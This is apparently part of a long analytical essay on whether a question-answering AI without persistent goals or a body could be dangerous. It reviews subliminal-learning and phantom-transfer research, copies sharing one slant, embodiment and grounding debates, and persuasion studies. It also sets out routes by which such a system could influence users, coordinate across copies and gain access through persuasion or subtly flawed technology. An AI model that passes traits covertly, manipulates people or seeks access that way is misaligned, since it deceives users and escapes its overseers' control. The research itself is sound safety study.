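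A developer can at least search for the word "goblin", but Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through text that shows no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. One model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. They then train the student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on those numbers without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

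Researchers still dispute why this happens. One proposal is that the same weights serve many associations, so whatever makes "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers more likely. Training the student to produce those numbers would then make "owl" more likely too. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some support for a simple version of this. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the frequency of each number. In small models called Pythia, 40 to 92% of the effect remained, but in another family, OLMo, only 5 to 36% did.

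Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, blame a cheap training method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes each original matrix of weights, W₀, and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared width, called the rank, and α sets the size of the addition. For a matrix of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while an addition of rank 1 has 8,000. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished under full training. The effect also depended on context. One student learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves while the student's prompt opened with a standard line that named the model. Although the trait remained in the weights whether or not that line was present,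 the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its test answers with the line and 13% without it, compared with 9% for an untrained copy.

Feng and colleagues corrected part of this. When they tuned the training step size separately for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared, and lower ranks transferred the trait more strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Training all the weights can also transfer the trait, but it needs vastly more data. For each set-up, they report results at the step size that produced the strongest transfer, so these figures show how strong the effect can be, not how strong it usually is.

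The relationship between teacher and student also matters a great deal. Tang and colleagues compared students with control models that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers, and counted how many students beat every control:

| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
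| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo, so a trait can pass between models that don't share a starting point. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the effect between unrelated models is usually slight. If the same holds for large models, a trait should pass much more easily between successive versions of one model than to a successor trained from scratch.

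A variant called phantom transfer, which Feng and colleagues also studied, uses answers to ordinary requests instead of lists of numbers. The researchers remove every answer in which the teacher refers to the thing it favours, for example the United Kingdom. The preference still passes to the student, sometimes even when the two models belong to different families. Later work found that people and AI judges can often spot traces of the preference in the filtered answers, which may explain why it transfers so widely.

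In all these experiments, the student's further training used only material produced by, or chosen with, a single biased teacher, whereas a developer normally mixes many sources. The teacher also wasn't trying to pass anything on. To do so deliberately, a question-answering system would need the persistent goal that premise 1 rules out, and some idea of which answers its developer would collect. The experiments do show that a system's leanings can outlast it even when no process keeps running, and that removing the visible signs of those leanings may not prevent this.

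### Many copies with one slant

A system that exists only while it answers can still answer a very large number of people at once. Genewein and colleagues list lossless copying among the advantages of digital minds over biological ones, since people can duplicate a program exactly, including the contents of its memory. Two copies of a model that receive the same text compute the same probabilities for the next token. Random sampling may give their users different words, but if the weights make "rent" slightly more likely than "buy" in answers about housing, they do so in every copy, even if the copies never communicate.

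Human advisers have biases too, but theirs differ and partly cancel out. A slant in shared weights adds up. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Imagine that each of them makes one decision a week with the help of an answer, and that a slant changes one decision in a thousand:

1,200,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,200,000 changed decisions a week

If people would otherwise split evenly and decide independently, the weekly total on each side would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 17,000. The slant would be roughly 70 times as large. No user could detect it from a few conversations, but a company that analysed all the conversations could. This calculation is only an illustration, since OpenAI's users do not all use the same model and many never ask it about a decision.

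Many answers can share a slant without being part of a plan. The goblins appeared in an enormous number of answers, though nothing was working towards more goblins. In a plan, later steps depend on how the earlier ones turned out. If advice to rent pushed up rents, a planner who wanted people to have cheap housing would change the advice, while a system with only a slant would keep favouring "rent" until some new fact in the prompt outweighed it. A slant might still do serious harm if it changed decisions about, for instance, the dose of a medicine.

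The distinction would be less reassuring if the weights contained a persistent goal. Every copy would then have the same goal, and each could predict what the others would do by working out what it would do in their place. The copies might then manage some coordination without any contact. But this requires premise 1 to be false, and the number of copies is not evidence that it is.

### Whether a repeated answerer is already an agent

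Genewein and colleagues accept that a system could in theory be intelligent without being an agent, but they describe a question-answering model that deals with a persisting world as "an agent—whose action space is text-output". An action space is the set of actions available to an agent. Although the model may stop after each answer, Monday's answer affects what the user does, which affects what the user asks on Tuesday. An outside observer would see actions alternating with observations, much like the record of a program playing a game. Genewein and colleagues grant that such an agent has less control over events than one that can act directly, but they still think it could have an incentive to manipulate users, for example into asking questions with more predictable answers.

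If answering repeatedly in a world that persists between questions were enough to make a system an agent, a pocket calculator would be one, and the digits it displays would be its actions. Shopkeepers act on its answers, and today's total affects the sums they enter tomorrow. Karnofsky's distinction between displaying an option and carrying it out would disappear, because displaying would count as an action. We can define "agent" this broadly, but then calling a system an agent doesn't help us judge whether it is dangerous.

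*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent more strictly, as a system that pursues an objective by perceiving its surroundings, tracking their state, deciding, acting and adapting to the results. This excludes the calculator, which gives the same answer to the same sum whatever happened last time. It also excludes a single call to a language model.

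A daily weather forecast is a harder case because it involves most of the loop. Every day the computer takes in new measurements, corrects its running estimate of the state of the atmosphere when they disagree with it, and publishes the result. Yet few people would call it an agent, apparently because it does not choose a forecast for the effects that forecast will have. Another review, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), draws a similar line between predicting an answer and selecting an intervention.

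| | Takes in new information about the world | Adjusts later answers to it | Selects answers for their later effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | No |
| Daily weather forecast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model, one isolated question | Only what the question contains | No | Depends on its training |
| Language model with a long conversation or stored memory | Yes, through text | Yes | Depends on its training |

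*From AGI to ASI* is therefore right about the structure of the situation, but that structure alone doesn't make a system dangerous. The last column matters most, and how often the system runs doesn't determine it. If a developer scores each answer as soon as the model has written it, training doesn't directly reward the model for influencing what the user does next week. If the developer scores answers by whether the user comes back next week, training favours answers that influence people over time, even if each run lasts only a few seconds.

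## What a body contributes to general intelligence

The third premise of the argument for harmlessness is that the system has no body. One reason to find this reassuring is that a machine without a body can act only through people. Some philosophers and roboticists offer another reason, that intelligence itself comes from having a body. If they are right, nobody can build a generally intelligent system that only answers questions, so nobody needs to fear one. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skill out of their definition of general intelligence, but a system might still need a body to acquire the abilities they include.

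A body might contribute grounding, practice and needs. Grounding is the connection between words and the things they stand for. A person who talks about lemons, for example, has usually tasted one. Practice lets a creature see what its actions lead to, and needs give it something to care about. These can occur separately. A camera bolted to a wall could supply some grounding but no practice, a program in a simulated kitchen can practise without having needs, and a bacterium needs sugar but has no words to ground.

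### Whether words need grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry would lead only to more characters, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. A language model seems to be a clear case because, as Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, it represents a word through the other words that tend to occur near it.

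Harnad's remedy was to tie some words directly to the senses. A child who can pick out horses and stripes by sight can learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise one at the zoo. So even on Harnad's account, most words don't need a direct tie to the senses, as long as they can be defined using words that have one. In *Language writ large*, a later dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad finds that the model has no words tied to the senses, and suggests that some of its apparent understanding comes from regularities in human language that show up only at a very large scale.

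Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a story in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is excellent at finding patterns and eventually can predict how B will reply to almost anything. O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

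Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it can congratulate A in the words B used for other inventions, and A will read meaning into them. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon out of them. O can't help because it doesn't know what sticks and bears are like.

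Bender and Koller use the story to support a claim about meaning, which they define as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, usually something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn this relation, because it has seen only one side of it. The bear episode adds the claim that this lack of meaning will eventually show in the system's performance. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were useless.

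The claim about performance has not held up well, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. One reason is that O had overheard only two people, who presumably never discussed bears, while a language model's training text includes accounts by many people who have met one. The advice would help A just as much even if, as Bender and Koller could reply, the model only passes on what those people meant. The claim about performance is the one that matters for judging what answers can do to the world, and experiments can test it.

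### What text reveals about colour, space and touch

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing the concepts of a system that has only read text with those of one that has also had experience. If the concepts don't measurably differ, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question at hand. Many such comparisons have been made, and the results depend a good deal on what the researchers ask for.

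Colour can only be seen, but Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that text-only models partly reproduce the arrangement of colours that people perceive. If two colours look alike, the models' internal representations of their names tend to be close together, and the match is better for warm colours than for cool ones. People apparently talk about similar colours in similar ways, so text reflects some of the structure of colour vision. Text-only models also represent geography. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed place names to the Llama 2 models and used a simple linear formula to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the network's internal activity. In the largest model, the formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in location.

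*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader study. The researchers had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales, using the same instructions as the thousands of people who had already rated them. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agree with each other. In the table, a model "matches" people on a scale if there was no credible evidence that it agreed with them less than they agreed with each other.

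| Kind of scale | Example, for the word "flower" | Comparisons in which the model matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense or movement | How arousing is it? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | How much do you experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that a mind without a body lacks something a body would provide, because GPT-4 accounts for all six of the matches on the sensory and motor scales. On touch, the text-only GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement by 1.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4 exceeded it by 0.43. GPT-4 also did better than people on actions of the hand and arm, although it has no body. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on scales closely related to vision, which suggests that training on images helped.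 They couldn't isolate that effect, since the two models differ in other ways and OpenAI publishes few details of their training.

It's also unclear how much these ratings reflect knowledge of flowers. A botanist who had lost the sense of smell might give odd answers about how people experience a rose and still be the best person to ask about roses. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested whether the gap would close without any new senses. They trained GPT-4o mini further on human ratings of some words and tested it on others. The correlation between which words the model treats as similar and which words people treat as similar rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than the ratings of particular words. Training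 on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped much less, which suggests that part of the improvement came from learning how to give ratings.

Newer and larger models still differ from people when they aren't told what to attend to. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns like "justice" and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the replies into sensory and motor content, feelings and other inner states, social content, and word association, then measured whether the same nouns drew the same kinds of reply from models as from people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model reached 0.38, while two groups of people would reach an estimated 0.97. The models produced more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did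 no better. When asked directly for ratings, however, the best model came within about 0.1 of human agreement, and larger models did better.

So the models have much of the relevant information but don't bring it up the way people do. This could matter when a model gives advice. Someone who asks how to close a factory may get an answer that covers severance pay correctly but leaves out how the workers will feel, unless the question mentions their feelings. It is hard to see this as a barrier to general ability, though, because a user can get the information by asking the right question.

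People who are blind from birth give some idea of how much a mind can learn about appearance indirectly. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 such people, and two groups of sighted people, to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect more agreement on colour, since sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. The blind participants' errors suggested that they instead inferred appearance from facts such as the kind of animal and where it lives. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can work out that it has fur.

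A blind person still has a body, with touch, hearing and a lifetime of moving about, so this evidence shows only that vision is dispensable. Still, it makes a text-trained model's ability to answer questions about appearance less puzzling, because blind people and models can both infer a feature from other things they have learned. The problem of grounding may be shrinking anyway, because many current models also learn from pictures and sound, which gives them some connection to the world beyond words without giving them a body.

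### Whether intelligence needs practice

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that computers would not become intelligent by following rules. People know how far to stand from someone they are talking to, and adjust the distance for a friend, a stranger or a noisy room, but hardly anyone could write down the rule. Dreyfus thought that most common sense is skill of this kind, which we acquire by having a body and living among other people. Anyone who tried to write it down as rules for a machine would need further rules for when to apply each one, and those would need further rules in turn, without end.

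Dreyfus was right about the programs of the time, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. Part of his objection doesn't apply to neural networks, because they learn from examples, and what they learn is closer to a skill than to a set of rules. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart wrote that a network might learn to generalise, but that it would generalise as we do only if it had our needs and emotions and a humanlike body that could get hurt. Their claim doesn't rule out a machine that generalises differently from us and is still very capable.

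Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar view by building robots that had no central model of their surroundings. One simple layer of control kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards places that looked interesting. Brooks pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that can see and move, then only a very short time to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once perception and movement are in place.

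Machines have since acquired these abilities in the opposite order. They could write a passable law essay before they could reliably fold a shirt. Brooks was therefore right that seeing and moving are harder to engineer, but a machine evidently doesn't have to master them first. Human evolution couldn't skip them because there was no text to learn from, whereas a language model learns from text written by people who had already seen and moved through the world.

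Yann LeCun thinks that the shortcut leads to a dead end. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised more than a billion dollars to pursue a different approach. In a lecture in April 2026, which Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports, he called current AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". What they lack, in his view, is a world model, a system that predicts what an action will lead to. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe the idea in words that amount to a simple formula:

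ŝₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the system's description of the world at time t, aₜ is an action it imagines taking, and ŝₜ₊₁ is the state it predicts will follow. To plan, the system would imagine different series of actions, using each prediction as the starting point for the next, until it found a series that ended close to the state it had been asked to bring about. Infants seem to build such a model by experiment. At around eight months, LeCun says, a baby in a high chair will throw one toy after another on the floor and watch it fall, and by ten months most have learned that unsupported objects drop, so a helium balloon fascinates them.

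LeCun doubts that predicting text can produce a good world model, or that the same method would work on video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited. But even a tiny greyscale picture of 100 by 100 dots, each with 256 possible shades, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. Nobody can compute a useful probability for each of them, and a network that has to output a single picture produces a blurred average. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has one network that turns each scene into an abstract description and another that predicts the next description. If a bottle falls off a table, the system should predict that it will land and perhaps splash, and ignore the position of every droplet. The main technical difficulty is that the networks can make perfect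 but useless predictions by giving every scene the same description.

He also has an argument about quantity. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun puts all the text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes. The sum works out if the child has been awake for 16,000 hours and the eyes send about two million bytes a second to the brain:

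16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A four-year-old who was born blind has received almost none of those bytes and can still talk, reason and find things around the house, so the comparison doesn't show that intelligence depends on them. Most of what reaches the eyes repeats what reached them a moment earlier, whereas people usually write something down because they think it worth saying. LeCun's better evidence is that no domestic robot can take over the housework and no car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, though driverless taxis do carry passengers in some cities.

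### Proofs and robots

In October 2026, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. That exception is a large one. In the same month, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which grew out of a puzzle about how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. This seemed the branch of mathematics most likely to require experience of turning things in space, which the models don't have.

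In autumn 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). This makes it hard to maintain that such successes are less than they seem, as some critics had argued earlier in the year. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argued that proofs of some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős came from searching quickly through existing techniques and recombining them.

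Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a model without a body can practise on proofs and get feedback from a program that checks them. LeCun's argument has more force in fields where answers have to be tested in the physical world. To find out whether a new glue will hold in the rain, for example, somebody has to make it and test it, although that needn't be the model.

Experiments with robots show which parts of physical competence can come from text. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google connected a language model to a wheeled robot with one arm. If someone reported a spilled drink, the language model estimated how useful each of the robot's skills, such as finding a sponge, would be as the next step. A second network, trained on the robot's own experience, estimated how likely that skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. The robot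 multiplied the two numbers and carried out the skill with the highest product. Moving from a mock kitchen to a real one hurt the robot's physical performance much more than its planning, which drew on text. It chose a correct plan for 84% of requests in the mock kitchen and 81% in the real one, but the share it completed fell from 74% to 60%.

Later systems combine both parts in one network, called a vision-language-action model. Developers take a model trained on pictures and text and train it further on recordings of robots, with each arm movement written as a short string of tokens, so the network produces movements the same way it produces words. The earlier training on pictures and text helps the machine act in the world. Google DeepMind's RT-2, in 2023, had a 62% success rate with unfamiliar objects and settings, compared with 32% for a predecessor that had learned mostly from robot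 data.

Robots are still unreliable. Quentin Garrido of AMI Labs proposed in October 2026 combining vision-language-action models with world models, and presented a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks, as 김 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*. If success on each task were independent, a robot would finish a chore made up of five such tasks about 17% of the time. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August that the biggest bottleneck is generalisation, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI"下一个必争之地"会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). Robots that have practised in one setting often fail in another.

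Practice with a body therefore seems necessary, at least for now, for skilled movement. It is not necessary for abstract reasoning, and much of what everyday planning requires can be learned second-hand. The disputed intermediate case is predicting what will happen in a physical situation that nobody has described. LeCun told an audience in Seoul that language models do not do this reliably, as Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. He may well be right, but his proposed remedy is training on video and other sensory data, and a system can learn from video without ever having moved anything.

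### Whether intelligence needs something to care about

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the enactive view in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Thompson developed it further in *Mind in Life* (2007). Its supporters think both sides of this debate should start from a more basic fact, that a living thing has to keep itself going. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it will die without food, and sugar is food only because some creature needs it. They believe all meaning begins this way, and that thinking is a refined form of what the bacterium does. On this view, a machine with nothing to lose could process symbols forever without understanding any of them, because nothing would matter to it.

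In her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell connects this idea with the uneven performance of language models. People are curious, intervene in the world and care about the results, whereas a language model has no drives of its own. Mitchell suspects that this difference is related to the models' peculiar mistakes. In one test, researchers at Apple took a simple sum about someone picking kiwis and added the irrelevant remark that five of them were rather small. Several models did much worse on problems altered in this way. A child who wanted the kiwis would have counted the small ones too.

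That explanation is plausible, but there are others. A model may get the kiwi problem wrong because nearly every number in its training problems had to be used. Developers can correct that by training it on problems with irrelevant numbers, without giving it any needs. Training also supplies a crude substitute for needs. Rewarding a model with a higher score for correct answers shapes it to get things right, much as natural selection shaped bacteria to find sugar, even if wrong answers do the model no harm. Unlike a bacterium, the systems that produced the proofs of 2026 did not have their survival at stake.

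If the enactive view were right about general intelligence, a machine would need to have needs of its own in order to think well, and so it would have something to protect. Its goals would last from one conversation to the next, which would make premise 1 of the argument for harmlessness false. An enactivist who says that a purely question-answering general intelligence is impossible can't also offer it as an example of a safe design.

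### The oracle in *Nature*

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued that systems of roughly this kind already exist. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does. They judge a machine as we judge other people, by what it can do across many fields. Johnson, writing for the university, describes three ascending levels of evidence: ordinary conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. The four thought that the best models had reached the first two levels. The autumn's proofs have since provided good evidence that models have reached the third in mathematics.

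Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces an argument that general intelligence does not require a body. Its proponents argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser, and this did not diminish his intelligence. They grant that language models do not form goals independently or act unprompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of correct answers that speaks only when asked. They hold that such a system could be intelligent without any autonomy.

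Hawking is a weaker example than he seems because he had an ordinary working body until his early twenties. His case shows that an intelligent adult can manage with very little movement, but it doesn't show whether someone could become intelligent without ever having moved. Will Conner, a reader who replied on Daily Nous, made the related objection that people who think bodies matter usually mean that intelligence requires a creature to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which the examples don't address. Another reader, Daniel Story, pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and then calls it bias to count tasks that involve movement.

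Language models are better evidence than Hawking that intelligence doesn't require movement, because they became capable without ever moving. But they don't show that intelligence could arise in a world without bodies, since all their training text came from people who had them.

Other critics object to judging by behaviour at all. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also replying on Daily Nous, brought up the old example of an enormous table that lists a good answer to every possible question. The table would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that we know language models work by statistically predicting tokens, and that this explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that engineers built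 these systems to produce the outward signs of thought, so the signs prove little.

These objections may be sound as philosophy of mind, but they give little reassurance about safety. If Maudlin's table contained working instructions for making a nerve agent, it would be as dangerous as a chemist who gave the same answers. Salvaggio concedes that computer code either runs or doesn't, whatever produced it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues raise a different objection. They would reserve the term "general intelligence" for systems that can pursue goals on their own across many environments, and the oracle in *Nature* doesn't meet that standard. But that is a choice about terminology, and a system that falls short of their definition could still give dangerous expert answers in virology.

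### Which gaps matter for catastrophe

*Turing cycles*, a short response to the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as a set of intertwined abilities, so a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another. This description fits the evidence well. The question for safety is whether a catastrophe would require the abilities the machine lacks.

Skilled movement is the most obvious thing a body contributes. It would matter a great deal if a machine had to build a weapon or guard its own power supply unaided. But a question-answering AI gives its answers to a person, who can carry them out. A model that cannot pour from a flask can still explain what to pour, so its lack of motor skill does very little to restrain it.

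A poor grasp of unfamiliar physical situations is a more serious limitation, since it would spoil some harmful plans, but it also makes accidents more likely. Suppose somebody asks for a new kind of harmful device and the model overlooks that the casing will crack when it gets hot. The device fails, and so does the plan. But the same weakness would affect an engineer who asks in good faith about a dam or a chemical plant. LeCun himself says that it might be dangerous to let systems act when they can't predict the consequences, and the same applies to people who act on such a system's advice.

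Many routes to disaster also don't depend on the abilities a model may lack without a body. Attacks on computer systems happen in code, where models are strong and feedback is immediate, and persuasion happens in language. Even in chemistry and biology, much of what an attacker needs to know is how to follow procedures that people have already carried out and written up, though the attacker would still have to get them to work.

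This gap may close even if the machine never has a body. According to The Next Web, AMI Labs' video models can already detect physically impossible events on screen, and they learned to do this from video. A future question-answering system could include such a model and be much better at predicting what will happen when someone follows its instructions. It would still have no body, and premise 3 would be just as true of it.

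## How a system without a body could act through people

A machine may need a body to be powerful, even if it can become intelligent without one. Many people find premise 3 reassuring for this reason. A system that only prints text can't push anyone, dig anything up or pull a trigger, so it also seems unable to threaten humanity.

### Mueller's argument about effectors

In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller traces the fear of superhuman machines to three connected fallacies, one of which concerns physical power. An effector is anything through which a system changes the physical world, such as an arm or a truck. Mueller argues that a threat to humanity would need effectors on a vast scale, along with the energy to run them and a constant flow of supplies. A machine that only answers questions has none of these, however good its answers are, so it would have to do much more before it could endanger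 humanity.

Stories about runaway machines tend to skip the problem of physical work. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people provide all three. An AI could design a better excavator, but people would still have to build and operate it.

The usual reply is that the world is already full of effectors, meaning people and machines that can act physically, and many of them respond to words. A president can start a war by giving orders, without firing a gun. Someone who follows an AI's advice becomes its effector in much the same way, and so does a firm that person hires or a factory robot that runs code they copied from an answer. These effectors already have their own supplies, such as fuel and spare parts. With a question-answering system, at least one person always has to act on an answer before any of this can happen.

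The comparison with a president is a little generous to the machine, though. Soldiers obey a president because of the office, and a chatbot holds no office. It has to persuade people, or benefit from their habit of taking its suggestions. The argument that it could still bring about a catastrophe has four steps:

1. The system's words change what people believe.
2. Their new beliefs change what they do.
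3. What they do gives the system more access, for example to money, computer networks or people in power.
4. That access is enough for a catastrophe.

Because each step depends on the ones before it, the chance of the whole is a product. Somebody who gives every step an even chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence one chance in sixteen. (Whether the system would want more access is a question about premise 1. These steps concern what it could achieve.)

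*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treats persuasion as a confined AI's fastest way to gain power, but adds that the AI could also offer people a brilliant technology with a harmful flaw they cannot detect. They would build it because it worked, regardless of what they thought of the AI's opinions.

### Persuasion in conversation

The step from words to beliefs has by far the most evidence. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 ten-minute online debates with 900 people, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

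When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's view were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. Leaving out ties, this means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

Without personal details about the person it was debating, GPT-4 was not reliably better than a human opponent. The advantage it had with those details may owe less to tailoring its arguments to each individual than it first seemed. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The direct comparison between GPT-4 with the details and without them is not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

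A debate about school uniforms can't show whether people were misled or informed, because the question has no correct answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. Of their 1,242 participants, 888 answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading them. For each question, the researchers secretly told the partner which answer to argue for.

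| | Alone | With a human persuader | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the partner argued for the right one | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong one | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Models aren't always more persuasive than people. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders, although it was better at misleading people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results across earlier studies varied widely, largely because of differences in context.

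Claude's lead in the quiz also shrank, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by roughly a point with each question after that. People who had seen through one of its wrong arguments then followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise, whereas seeing through a human partner made almost no difference. So a machine that misleads people loses some of their trust if they notice. Many people can recognise a wrong answer to a trivia question, but a patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together may have no way to tell if the answer is wrong.

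### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, with Tappin and other colleagues. It later appeared in *Science*. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive standard model moved the average rating by nearly 12 points compared with a control group.

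A model's prompt and its training after pre-training affected persuasion more than its size or what it knew about the user. Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and knowing about the user added about 0.4. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after pre-training. A prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence scored 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told it to be persuasive, and it also did better than prompts for storytelling or moral appeals. Each extra checkable factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

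When the March version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what made it persuasive. When the team told another model, Llama 3.1, to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Errors probably increase because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

This kind of persuasion need not be expensive. The team had a small open model write at least twelve candidate replies each time, and trained a second model to predict how much each one would change the listener's mind. Sending the reply with the highest prediction made the small model, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o.

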